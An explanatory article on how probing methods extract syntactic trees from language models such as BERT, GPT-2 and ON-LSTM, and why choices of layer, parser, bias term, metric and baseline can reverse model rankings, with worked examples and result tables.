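# Why probing methods disagree, and how a single probe can mislead comparisons between models

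## What a probe measures and how it is used to rank models

A probe is a procedure that reads a property of a text, such as its grammatical structure, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. Researchers use probes to find out what a network has learned, and many also use the scores to rank networks. In *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) built parse trees from the internals of two language models, and GPT-2 scored 31 points to BERT's 25. When they used another method on the same models and sentences, BERT scored 36 to GPT-2's 32.

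A rank reversal occurs when model A scores above model B under one method and below it under another. Reversals matter because researchers also try to explain rankings. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-2 and XLNet scored above BERT. They suggested that predicting words one after another might teach a model more about syntax than filling in blanks does, though they said it was hard to be sure. If the ranking depends on the method, there may be no difference between the models to explain.

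### Layers, representations and attention

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them. A word's vector after a given layer is its representation at that layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

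A probe can take a model's attention weights as input instead of its representations. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which use attention to move information between words. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a "query" vector *q* and a "key" vector *k*, both of length *d*, for every word. The weight that word *i* places on word *j* is exp(*qᵢ*·*kⱼ*/√*d*), divided by the sum of that expression over all the words available to *i*, so the weights for each word add up to 1. For a sentence of *n* words, each head produces an *n* by *n* table of weights, which the probe can use.

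Six models recur in the early work on probing:

- **BERT**: Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the word pieces in a text and trained a Transformer to restore them from the context on both sides.
- **GPT-2**: Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained a Transformer to predict the next word of web pages, so a word's representation depends only on that word and those to its left.
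- **RoBERTa**: Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design and retuned its training, having found the original badly undertrained.
- **XLNet**: the Transformer of *XLNet* (2019) also predicts words one at a time, but in varying orders, which brings in context from both sides.
- **ELMo**: the vectors of *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) come from a two-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, here once in each direction.
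- **fastText**: Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, gave each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence, by adding up vectors for the strings of letters inside it.

Much of the evidence still concerns these old models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in Transformers and found that BERT alone supplied 30% of the results. Only 13% of the studies compared models that use the context on both sides of a word with models that use only the context to its left. Anyone asking which kind learns more syntax has to rely on that small group of papers.

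### Two trees for one sentence

Take the sentence "The chef ate the soup". A constituency tree groups its words into nested phrases:

```
    ┌──────┴──────┐
    │         ┌───┴────┐
 ┌──┴──┐      │     ┌──┴──┐
The   chef   ate   the   soup
```

A dependency tree has no phrases. It links each word to the word it depends on, with the main verb at the top:

```
        ate
     ┌───┴───┐
    chef    soup
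     │       │
    The     the
```

Some constituency trees have a fixed shape that doesn't depend on the words. In a right-branching tree, every phrase splits into its first word and the rest. English tends towards this shape. For example, "ate the soup" splits into "ate" and "the soup", and "the soup" then splits into "the" and "soup".

### Reading a tree out of a frozen model

To probe a model, a researcher freezes its parameters, runs sentences through it, and records what its layers compute. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model further and changes its parameters.

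Some probes apply a fixed rule. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between the representations, or the attention weights, of each pair of neighbouring words. Their method in effect cuts the sentence at the largest distance, then repeats the cut inside each part. Suppose the distances in "The chef ate the soup" are 0.2 between "The" and "chef", 0.9 between "chef" and "ate", 0.6 between "ate" and "the", and 0.1 between "the" and "soup". The first cut separates "The chef" from "ate the soup", and the next separates "ate" from "the soup", which gives the correct constituency tree.

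Other probes are trained on correct answers. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) used sentences with known dependency trees to train a matrix *B* so that the squared distance ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖² between the representations of two words is as close as possible to the number of links between them in the tree. In the example, "chef" and "soup" should end up two links apart, and "chef" and the second "the" three. Hewitt and Manning then turned the distances back into a tree by taking the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance.

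### Scoring the tree

F1 compares the phrases in a constituency tree with those in the correct tree, ignoring single words and the whole sentence, which every tree contains. The correct tree above has three phrases: "The chef", "ate the soup" and "the soup". The right-branching tree for the same sentence has "chef ate the soup", "ate the soup" and "the soup". Two of its three phrases are correct, so its precision *P* is 2/3. It finds two of the three correct phrases, so its recall *R* is also 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 2/3 here, or 67 on the usual scale of 100.

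The common score for dependency trees is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the correct links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring their direction and grammatical label. A chain that joins each word to the next gets three of the four links in the example right, so its UUAS is 75%. It has "ate–the" where it should have "ate–soup".

Neither the right-branching tree nor the chain uses a language model, so their scores serve as baselines, meaning scores obtainable without the knowledge being tested. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text with trees drawn by people, right-branching trees reached an F1 of 39.4 and left-branching trees 8.7. Six of the eight pretrained models in that study, read without a trained probe, scored below the right-branching baseline. By contrast, the chain scored lower than Hewitt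 and Manning's probe, with a UUAS of 48.9 compared with 82.5 for the probe on the best layer of BERT-large.

Another baseline is a network with random parameters, which shows how much a trained probe can contribute by itself. Kim and colleagues obtained 40.1 from XLNet with their fixed rule. When they trained a linear layer on correct trees and left XLNet frozen, the score at the best layer rose to 65.1. The same kind of layer on a randomly initialised XLNet reached 41.2, slightly more than the pretrained model scored under the fixed rule. Comparing a score from one method with a score from the other therefore doesn't show which network knows more grammar.

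### The choices inside a probing result

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) expresses a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model, and the data used to train and test the probe. In an experiment, these break down into a longer list of decisions.

| Choice | Typical options |
|---|---|
| Layer | The same layer in every model, or the best one for each |
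| Feature read | Representations or attention weights; one head or an average |
| Probe family | A fixed rule, a linear map, a small neural network |
| Training loss | Penalise errors in all distances between words, or only in the choice of links |
| Decoding rule | Cut at the largest distance; take the minimum spanning tree |
| Metric | F1 averaged over sentences or pooled over the corpus; UUAS |
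| Target annotation | Constituency or dependency; whether "to" or "Canada" heads "to Canada" |
| Data or prompt | Newspaper sentences, harmful requests, a question put to the model |
| Baseline | A fixed tree shape, an untrained network, random labels |

Any of these choices can change how the models rank, and the layer is a clear example. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-2's scores tended to fall from the lower layers to the higher ones, while the other models' scores generally rose. GPT-2 therefore compares better with the others at a low layer than at a high one. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the best layer for each model on separate validation sentences, though this makes the search for a layer part of the method.

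Changing the metric can reverse a ranking even when the probe and the data stay the same. Hewitt and Manning also reported DSpr, the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances over all pairs of words. Layer 15 of BERT-large scored higher than layer 16 on UUAS (82.5 to 81.7) but lower on DSpr (0.86 to 0.87). Both gaps are small, and the comparison is between two layers of one model, but the metrics do differ in what they measure. UUAS counts only neighbours in the tree, whereas DSpr also gives weight to distant pairs.

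The choice of data had a much larger effect in *False Sense of Security* (2025), which studies probes that detect harmful requests from the internals of Google's Gemma 3 models. On data similar to the probe's own training set, the probe scored 100.0% on the 27-billion-parameter model and 99.6% on the 4-billion one. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the scores fell to 16.5% and 29.5%, so the larger model went from leading by 0.4 points to trailing by 13. A 0.4-point lead so close to the maximum score is hardly enough to rank the models, but the HarmBench scores alone would clearly favor the smaller one.

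### When a score can rank models

A probe score belongs to a model and a method together. It can rank models only if the method treats them alike, and "alike" has a precise meaning here. Write the score of model *m* under method *p* as

*S*(*m*, *p*) = *a*(*m*) + *b*(*p*) + *c*(*m*, *p*),

where *a* is the model's average level over the methods, *b* is what the method adds to every model, and *c* is whatever remains for that particular pairing. Subtract the score of model B from that of model A under the same method and *b* drops out. What is left is the difference in *a*, which a ranking is meant to show, plus the difference in *c*.

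The term *b* shifts every model's score by the same amount. Suppose model A scores 40 and model B scores 34, and another method adds 10 points to each. The scores become 50 and 44, and A still leads by 6. A shift can badly mislead someone who wants to know how much grammar a model has learned, but it doesn't change the ranking.

The term *c* is an interaction between model and method, and it can reverse the order. In this invented example the second method again adds 10 points on average, but it adds 6 to A and 14 to B:

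| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 46 |
| Model B | 34 | 48 |

Model A leads by 6 points under the first method and trails by 2 under the second. Its average lead is 2 points, and the interaction between model and method shifts that lead by 4 points in either direction. Someone who ran only one method could not separate the average lead from the interaction.

Subtracting the right-branching baseline's score from every model's F1 lowers them all by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. If the baseline is instead an untrained copy of each model, the amount subtracted differs between models and the ranking may change, which is sometimes the purpose of the correction.

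Running the same code on every model can still treat the models differently. The first word of a sentence can attend only to itself in GPT-2 but to every word in BERT, so a rule that compares attention weights has a different set of weights to compare in each model. Probe size can also differ. Hewitt and Manning's probe is a matrix with as many rows and columns as the representation has numbers, so it has 589,824 trainable parameters for BERT-base and 1,048,576 for BERT-large. They ranked BERT-large above BERT-base and BERT-base above ELMo. The difference in probe size probably mattered little in their case, since matrices restricted to 64 or 128 dimensions did about as well as full ones.

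Some evidence suggests that interactions may not usually be large enough to reverse a ranking. Belinkov cites studies in which more complex probes raised the scores but left the relative trends much the same, as would happen if the change of probe raised every score by a similar amount. He calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal and notes that the pattern may flip under another measure, such as selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, lists comparing layers as an appropriate use of probing and judging a model's safety as an inappropriate one, but does not include ranking models against each other in either category.

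Two probing methods can both be sound even if they rank a pair of models in opposite orders. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Manning's paper, acknowledges that a probe can show only whether a model encodes syntax in a form that the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax. Two probes that test for different forms can therefore disagree about BERT and GPT-2 and both be right, provided nobody reads either score as a measure of syntactic knowledge in general.

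## A parser that favours right-branching trees, and the LSTM models it was used to compare

A ranking of models can also mislead when the method used to extract trees favours certain trees regardless of what the model has learned. In *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) examined a method that favours right-branching trees, which suit English. Other researchers had used the method as evidence that specially designed networks learn phrase structure from plain text. With the same method, an ordinary LSTM scored almost as high as those networks on the standard test sentences.

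### Two networks built to learn phrases

Both specialised networks learn by predicting the next word, without training on correct trees. Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017) introduced the first, the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN), in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*. For each word, PRPN computes a number called the "syntactic distance" from that word and a few words before it. A large distance should mark the start of a large phrase. The distances control how many earlier words the network uses to predict the next one, so training on prediction also adjusts the distances. They tested the trees built from these distances on WSJ10, the 7,422 sentences in the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank that have at most ten words once punctuation is removed. PRPN's trees scored an F1 of 70.0, and right-branching trees scored 61.7.

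Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018), in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, tried to reproduce this result and found that the original experiment had tuned and even trained the network on what was effectively the test set. They retrained PRPN on only the usual training sentences. Over five runs, the version tuned for predicting words averaged 70.5 on WSJ10 and 37.4 on section 23 of the treebank, the standard test set of 2,416 sentences of all lengths. Oddly, it beat the version tuned for parsing. Htut and colleagues concluded that PRPN was the first clear success of its kind. However, they used the original code, including its parser, so they could not tell from the replication how much of the score came from the parser.

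*Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) then built a similar idea into the memory of an LSTM. An LSTM carries a memory vector from word to word. At each word, a forget gate multiplies every number in the vector by a value between 0 and 1, where 0 erases the number and 1 keeps it. An ordinary LSTM sets each of these values separately. The ordered-neuron LSTM (ON-LSTM) adds a master forget gate whose values can only rise from the lowest position in the memory to the highest, so erasing a high position means erasing all the lower ones too. Information about a long phrase stays useful for many words, so the model should learn to store it in the high positions. A word that starts a new large phrase should then cause the model to erase much of its memory.

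Each word's score is the amount that the master gate erases. The network computes *D* positive weights that add up to 1, and the gate's values *f*₁, …, *f*_D are their running totals. The score is *D* − (*f*₁ + … + *f*_D). With four positions and weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the running totals are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. They add up to 2.3, so the score is 1.7, meaning the gate erases about 1.7 of the four positions.

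### The parser on four words

To turn the scores into a tree, both teams used the same greedy procedure, which starts from the whole sentence and works down:

1. Find the highest-scoring word in the current stretch of words.
2. If it is the first word, split it off. Otherwise cut just before it, so that it begins the right-hand part.
3. Do the same in every part that still has more than one word.

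An example is "Dogs chase small cats", with invented scores of 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. "Chase" has the highest score, so the first cut separates "Dogs" from "chase small cats". "Chase" also has the highest score in the right-hand part, where it comes first, so the parser splits it off from "small cats". The result is a right-branching tree, which happens to be correct.

The scores did not point to that tree, though. The 0.7 for "cats" suggests a sizeable boundary between "small" and "cats", and the parser never got to use it. An unbiased parser would treat each score as belonging to the gap before its word and would drop a gap once it had cut there. Its second cut would come before "cats". There is also a mirror-image parser, which cuts just after the highest-scoring word instead of before it. The three parsers build three different trees from the same scores:

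| Parser | Tree |
|---|---|
| Right-leaning | (Dogs (chase (small cats))) |
| Unbiased | (Dogs ((chase small) cats)) |
| Mirror-image | ((Dogs chase) (small cats)) |

Four different scores can be ordered in 24 ways. The right-leaning parser builds the fully right-branching tree for ten of these orderings and the fully left-branching tree for only two. The unbiased parser builds each of these trees for four orderings.

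Li, Mou and Keller (2019), in *An Imitation Learning Approach to Unsupervised Parsing*, noticed the problem a few months before Dyer and colleagues did. They pointed out that the main text on PRPN suggests the unbiased rule, which gives poor F1 scores. The published scores came from the right-leaning rule, which appears only in the supplementary material and the code.

### Trees it cannot build and phrases it builds too often

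Dyer and colleagues proved two things about the parser. The first is that some trees are out of its reach. Five words have 14 possible binary trees, and the parser can build 13 of them. Their example of the missing one is

((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))

The parser cuts between "trees" and "grow" only if "grow" has the highest score. It then has to split off "grow" by itself, so it can never join "grow" to "branches". If brackets are written around phrases but not around single words, the parser can build exactly those binary trees that don't contain the pattern ")((". The row totals in OEIS's *Triangle read by rows* give the number of these trees. The parser can build 35 of the 42 possible trees for six words and 2,327 of the 4,862 for ten, and the share keeps falling towards zero as sentences get longer.

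The second result is that, if all orders of the scores are equally likely, the last *l* words of a sentence are twice as likely to form a phrase as the first *l* words, for any *l* from two up to one less than the sentence length. Under the parser's rule, the last *l* words form a phrase if the highest score among these words and the one just before them belongs to that preceding word or to the first of the *l* words. The probability of this is 2/(*l* + 1). The first *l* words form a phrase only if the word after them scores higher than all of them, which has probability 1/(*l* + 1). In a four-word sentence, the last two words therefore form a phrase two times in three and the first two words one time in three.

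English has many phrases that run to the end of the sentence, so the second property raises F1 even though the first lowers it. To see which matters more, Dyer and colleagues simulated random trees. With the parser's right skew, these scored 37.5 on WSJ10, compared with 33.7 when all binary trees were equally likely and 31.6 with the opposite skew. On section 23, the figures were 19.9, 18.3 and 16.8. Li and colleagues later gave the right-leaning parser random scores and found that it did 3.22 points better on English than on English with the word order reversed. This is close to the 3.1-point gap between the two skews on section 23, as expected, because reversing the sentences has the same effect as mirroring the parser.

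### An ordinary LSTM under the same parser

Dyer and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters on the Penn Treebank to compare with the ON-LSTM, which had three layers and 25 million parameters. An ordinary LSTM has no master gate, so they added up its forget gates at each word to measure how much it was erasing, and passed these sums to the parser. They used the published scores for the ON-LSTM.

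| Source of the trees | Parser | WSJ10 | Section 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, best layer | Right-leaning | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers | Right-leaning | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers | Mirror-image | 46.3 | 33.8 |
| Fixed right-branching trees | None | 56.6 | 39.8 |

On section 23, the ON-LSTM leads the ordinary LSTM by 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.5 points across its five training runs. Both models beat the right-branching baseline, the ON-LSTM by 7.9 points and the ordinary LSTM by 7.2, so the special memory seems to add very little there. In a later replication, *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons* (Zhang, 2020), five new ON-LSTMs averaged 46.4, slightly below the ordinary LSTM. The ON-LSTM's 5-point lead on WSJ10 is harder to dismiss.

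The two networks were not exactly matched. The ON-LSTM's score comes from the best of its three layers, while the ordinary LSTM's comes from both of its layers together. Separately, those two layers scored 43.7 and 45.1 on section 23. The ordinary LSTM also predicted words slightly better, with a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 54.6, against 56.2 for the ON-LSTM.

Switching to the mirror-image parser lowered the ordinary LSTM's score by 13.8 points on WSJ10 and 13.2 on section 23, putting it below the right-branching baseline on both. The parser's bias explains only part of this drop, since the same switch lowers the scores of random trees by only 5.9 and 3.1 points. Part of the rest probably comes from cuts in the wrong place. Heavy erasing should mark the first word of a new phrase, but the mirror-image parser cuts one position too late and puts that word at the end of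 the old phrase.

Dyer and colleagues did not run the ON-LSTM with the mirror-image parser. Its score might have fallen more or less than the ordinary LSTM's, so their experiment does not show whether the ranking of the two models depends on the parser. It does show that a high score under the parser that favours right-branching trees is weak evidence for a special architecture.

### What an unbiased parser changed

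In *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling*, Du, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained their own ON-LSTM and ran it with both the right-leaning and the unbiased parser. They also trained a second version on correct trees as well as word prediction, with a separate set of scores for the trees.

| Network | Parser | WSJ10 | Section 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM | Right-leaning | 69.5 | 44.2 |
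| ON-LSTM | Unbiased | 63.2 | 39.0 |
| ON-LSTM taught with trees | Right-leaning | 65.7 | 45.5 |
| ON-LSTM taught with trees | Unbiased | 77.6 | 61.3 |

With the unbiased parser, the plain ON-LSTM's score falls to 39.0 on section 23, just below the 39.8 of the baseline, which uses trees with a fixed shape. On the short sentences of WSJ10, it still beats the baseline by 6.6 points. Du and colleagues also counted how many words were the left branch of the phrase directly above them and how many were the right branch. The ratio of left to right was 1.08 with the unbiased parser, 2.09 with the right-leaning one and 2.22 in the correct trees, so most of the resemblance to English on this measure came from the parser.

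The choice of parser also reverses the ranking of the two versions on WSJ10. The version trained with trees leads by 14.4 points under the unbiased parser but trails by 3.8 under the right-leaning one. Its training put the gap scores in the right order, and the unbiased parser uses all of that order. The right-leaning parser ignores some of it, because after a cut it often splits off the next word regardless of the other scores. This improves the trees when the scores are poor but makes them worse when the scores are good. On section 23, the version trained with trees leads under both parsers, but its lead shrinks from 22.3 points to 1.3 under the right-leaning one.

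This comparison tests each of two models under both parsers, and it shows that the choice of parser can reverse a ranking. But Du and colleagues did not include an ordinary LSTM, so the question Dyer and colleagues left open is still unanswered.

### The baseline can move too

Even the score of a fixed tree shape varied between these studies. Htut and colleagues reported 16.5 for right-branching trees on section 23, while Shen, Tan and colleagues reported 39.8. Both teams listed 37.4 for PRPN, so it appears to beat the right-branching baseline by about 21 points in the first table and to trail it by about 2 in the second.

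Punctuation is probably the cause. On another collection of sentences, Li, Mou and Keller found that right-branching trees scored 58.5 without punctuation and 18.5 with it. In a correct tree the final full stop attaches near the top, but a right-branching tree puts it at the bottom, inside every phrase that runs to the end of the sentence. PRPN scored 46.0 without punctuation and 51.6 with it, so it beat the right-branching baseline only when punctuation was included. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) confirmed experimentally that PRPN was a strong model, but warned that differences in set-up make scores hard to compare across publications.

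### Evidence that does not rest on the parser's lean

The ON-LSTM's scores still reflect more than noise. Zhang compared the trees from the five retrained networks with each other and found an average F1 of 65.7, against 24.8 for random trees. The networks also made the same kind of mistake. In a sample of 30 subordinate clauses, such as "before prices stabilize", they placed the highest cut just before the verb in 67% to 90% of cases, whereas in the correct trees it always falls at the edge of the clause. Zhang suggests that this happens because a network that processes words from left to right cannot determine, at "before", whether a clause will follow.

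*The Limitations of Limited Context for Constituency Parsing* (2021) proves that the master forget gates can in principle encode any binary tree, including those the right-leaning parser cannot build. It also proves that, for some grammars, scores computed from left to right cannot give the correct tree with high probability. A better parser would therefore remove the restriction on which trees can be built, but not the limitation of scoring from left to right.

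Shen, Tan and colleagues also compared the two LSTMs without building trees, by checking whether each gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The ON-LSTM usually did better when a clause separated the verb from its subject, for example by 57% to 52% with one type of relative clause. The ordinary LSTM did better when the subject and verb were close together, though often by only a few points. The ON-LSTM's special memory may help it connect words that are far apart, but these results don't show that it is the better model of syntax overall.

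### Repairing the parser

The bias arises because the word that triggers a cut stays inside one of the two new parts. Dyer and colleagues proposed scoring the gaps between words, or every possible span of words. Once the parser has cut at a gap, that gap lies outside both parts and cannot trigger another cut. They thought it would be difficult to find something inside an ordinary LSTM that measures a gap or a span. Du and colleagues assigned each word's score to the gap before it, which is how Shen, Lin and colleagues had originally defined their distances. The rule that Kim and colleagues applied to BERT and GPT-2 also cuts at gaps and has no built-in bias.

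Dyer and colleagues objected to using a parser biased towards English to study how a learner might discover structure in any language, but not to using one only to parse English well. Even for studying learning, they would accept a directional bias if the model could also learn which direction its language takes. More recently, *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) reports the best parsing results in six languages with a method that learns an explicit grammar, and treats PRPN and the ON-LSTM as earlier work.

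## A bias term that swaps BERT and GPT-2

Kim and colleagues tested eight pretrained models with a parsing rule that, unlike the one behind the LSTM scores, has no built-in bias toward right-branching trees. They then ran every model again with an extra term that favors such trees. GPT2-medium, the 24-layer version of GPT-2, led BERT-large by 39.4 to 34.2 without the term, but BERT-large led by 44.4 to 42.3 with it.

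### From a frozen model to a tree

The method needs one number for each gap between neighbouring words. For the gap between words *wᵢ* and *wᵢ₊₁*, that number is

*dᵢ* = *f*(*g*(*wᵢ*), *g*(*wᵢ₊₁*)).

The function *g* returns either a word's representation at some layer or its row of attention weights from some head. The function *f* measures the distance between two of these vectors. If the model splits a word into pieces, the word's vector is the average over its pieces. The sentence is then cut at the largest distance first, as in the example "The chef ate the soup".

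The idea came from tables of attention weights, where Kim and colleagues noticed groups of neighbouring words with similar rows. These groups often matched phrases, such as "the price of plastics".

For representations, *f* can be the cosine distance, the sum of absolute differences (L1) or the straight-line distance (L2). For attention weights, it can be the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance, both of which compare probability distributions. The Hellinger distance between distributions *P* and *Q* is √(1 − Σ√(*pₖqₖ*)), so it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

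This method involves no training, but it still requires choosing a layer, a head and a distance function. A 12-layer model has 348 combinations and a 24-layer model has 888, counting the average of each layer's heads as an extra head. Kim and colleagues chose the combination with the highest F1 on section 22 of the Penn Treebank, which has 1,700 sentences with correct trees, and then used it on section 23.

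As a result, each model has its own setting. The setting for BERT-large was the average of all 16 heads in layer 17, with the Hellinger distance. For GPT2-medium it was head 13 of layer 10, with the Jensen–Shannon distance, and for XLNet-large it was the representations at layer 11, with the L2 distance. This allows each model to be scored at its best setting, but the scores don't compare the same part of each model. The choice of head probably also affects which phrases the method finds, since *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) found that the heads of BERT and RoBERTa capture only part of constituency grammar.

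### The bias term

The extra term raises the distances near the start of the sentence, so that the early gaps are cut first. For a sentence with *m* gaps, the new distance is

*d̂ᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *λ* · avg(*d*) · (1 − (*i* − 1)/(*m* − 1)),

where avg(*d*) is the average distance in the sentence and *λ* sets the strength. The first gap gets *λ* times the average, the last gap gets nothing, and the amount falls evenly in between. Kim and colleagues set *λ* to 1.5 for every model.

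Suppose a model gives "Dogs chase small cats" the distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their average is 0.3, so the first gap gets 0.45.

| Gap | Distance | Added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs / chase | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| chase / small | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| small / cats | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The original distances give the left-branching tree (((Dogs chase) small) cats). The new ones give (Dogs (chase (small cats))), which is right-branching and correct. The model's own distances were in exactly the wrong order, so the correct tree comes entirely from the added term.

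The same *λ* affects some models more than others. Consider two models with an average distance of 0.4, both of which start with a left-branching tree. One has the distances 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45. The bias term changes them to 0.95, 0.7 and 0.45, which makes the tree fully right-branching. The other has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which become 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, so the first cut still comes before the last word. Because the term has more effect when a model's distances are nearly equal than when they vary widely, it can change how the models rank.

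A very large *λ* would give every model the right-branching tree for every sentence, so all eight would tie with a score of 39.4.

### Eight models with and without the term

| Model | F1 without bias | F1 with bias | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 42.3 | 9.9 |
| BERT-large | 34.2 | 44.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 37.1 | 41.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT2-medium | 39.4 | 42.3 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 33.8 | 42.1 | 8.3 |
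| RoBERTa-large | 34.1 | 42.3 | 8.2 |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 48.3 | 8.2 |
| XLNet-large | 38.1 | 46.7 | 8.6 |

The two GPT-2 models gain far less from the bias than the other six. Among the 28 possible pairs of models, the bias reverses the order of seven and turns three into ties. Six of the seven reversals involve a GPT-2 model. XLNet-base comes first with and without the bias, although its lead over GPT2-medium without it is only 0.7 points.

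With the bias, all eight models beat the right-branching baseline of 39.4. The bias already favors the right-branching structure common in English, so this result is less impressive than it looks. A model that gave every gap the same distance would score exactly 39.4, so a model's own contribution is its margin above that score, which is 5.0 points for BERT-large, 2.9 for GPT2-medium and 8.9 for XLNet-base.

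### What the single score hides

Kim and colleagues also reported recall for six phrase types, meaning the share of correct phrases of each type that appear in the extracted trees.

| Phrase type | BERT-large, no bias | GPT2-medium, no bias | BERT-large, bias | GPT2-medium, bias | Right-branching trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate clause ("before prices stabilize") | 34% | 41% | 55% | 54% | 68% |
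| Noun phrase ("the soup") | 43% | 51% | 48% | 50% | 24% |
| Verb phrase ("ate the soup") | 27% | 21% | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| Prepositional phrase ("to Canada") | 39% | 67% | 52% | 56% | 42% |
| Adjective phrase ("too expensive") | 37% | 33% | 41% | 24% | 27% |
| Adverb phrase ("two years ago") | 57% | 44% | 62% | 41% | 38% |

Without the bias, neither model is better on every constituent type. GPT2-medium finds 67% of the prepositional phrases, while BERT-large finds 39%. GPT2-medium also leads on noun phrases and subordinate clauses. BERT-large leads on adverb phrases by 57% to 44%, and by smaller margins on verb and adjective phrases. Which model has the higher F1 depends partly on how common each type is in the test sentences. Prepositional phrases are very common in newspaper text, and adverb phrases are much rarer.

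The bias helps most with subordinate clauses and verb phrases, which often run to the end of the sentence. BERT-large gains 21 percentage points on each. Right-branching trees find more of both types than either model does, even with the bias, so this part of BERT-large's improvement is weak evidence of what BERT has learned. Its 62% on adverb phrases is better evidence, since right-branching trees find only 38% of those.

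### Did the bias help BERT or hurt GPT-2?

One explanation for the swap is that the bias supplied something BERT lacked, but GPT2-medium's results count against it. Kim and colleagues reasoned that if a model gains nothing from the bias, it may already have captured the right-branching shape of English. Most of the models gained a lot, so they concluded that these models had not properly captured it, at least as far as this method could show. By the same reasoning, GPT2-medium's small gain would mean that it had already captured more of that shape. But without the bias, its recall of verb phrases was 21%, the lowest of all eight models, and that figure should have been much higher if its trees had already branched to the right.

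The other explanation is that the bias masked something GPT-2 had. GPT2-medium's recall of prepositional phrases fell from 67% to 56%, and its recall of adjective phrases from 33% to 24%, whereas BERT-large improved on all six phrase types. However, Kim and colleagues chose the settings again after adding the bias, and the head selected for GPT2-medium changed from head 13 of layer 10 to head 1 of layer 2, so its two columns in the table describe different heads. The losses might come from the change of head rather than from the bias.

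Only BERT-large and the 12-layer GPT-2, of the eight models, kept exactly the same layer, head and distance function when the bias was added. The 12-layer GPT-2 led BERT-large by 37.1 to 34.2 without the bias and trailed by 41.3 to 44.4 with it, so the bias alone can reverse a ranking. The 12-layer GPT-2 did not lose recall on any type of phrase, which counts against masking. It gained 11 points each on verb phrases and subordinate clauses, about half as much as BERT-large.

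One possible reason is that BERT-large's distances differed less from one another than GPT-2's. The method averaged 16 heads for BERT-large but used a single head for GPT-2. Averaging tends to shrink the differences between distances, and the bias outweighs small differences more easily. The scores alone cannot confirm this explanation. Testing it would require comparing the distances themselves, or rerunning the method with *λ* adjusted so that the bias has an equally strong effect on each model.

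### The same models on other sentences

BERT-large and GPT2-medium did not swap places on MNLI, a collection of mostly shorter sentences with trees from an automatic parser. GPT2-medium scored higher than BERT-large both without the bias (49.1 to 37.0) and with it (53.9 to 51.7). XLNet-base, which ranked first on the Penn Treebank with and without the bias, ranked fifth on MNLI without it (39.0) and first with it (54.9).

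These scores are hard to interpret because a baseline of right-branching trees reaches 51.9 on MNLI. BERT-large with the bias scores almost the same, and its recall is within four points of the baseline's on every type of phrase, so its distances seem to have added almost nothing. GPT2-medium looks similar to the baseline even without the bias. It finds 61% of verb phrases but only 32% of noun phrases, compared with 75% and 28% for the baseline.

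The method can produce right-branching trees from GPT-2 even when the model's attention encodes no grammar. Each word in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and the words before it. If a head spreads its attention evenly over those words, the first word puts all its weight on itself, the second puts 1/2 on each of two words, and the third puts 1/3 on each of three. The Hellinger distances across the first three gaps are 0.54, 0.43 and 0.37, and they keep falling, so the method cuts the sentence from left to right. In BERT, each word can attend to the whole sentence, so the same even spread gives every word identical attention weights and all the distances are zero.

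This may explain much of GPT2-medium's 12-point lead on MNLI, but it can't explain the lead on the Penn Treebank, where the model found few verb phrases and many prepositional ones.

### Later methods that need no bias term

Cutting at the largest distance uses only the distances between adjacent words, and each cut is final. *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2020) instead gives every possible phrase a score, the average distance over all pairs of words inside it, and searches for the tree with the lowest total score.

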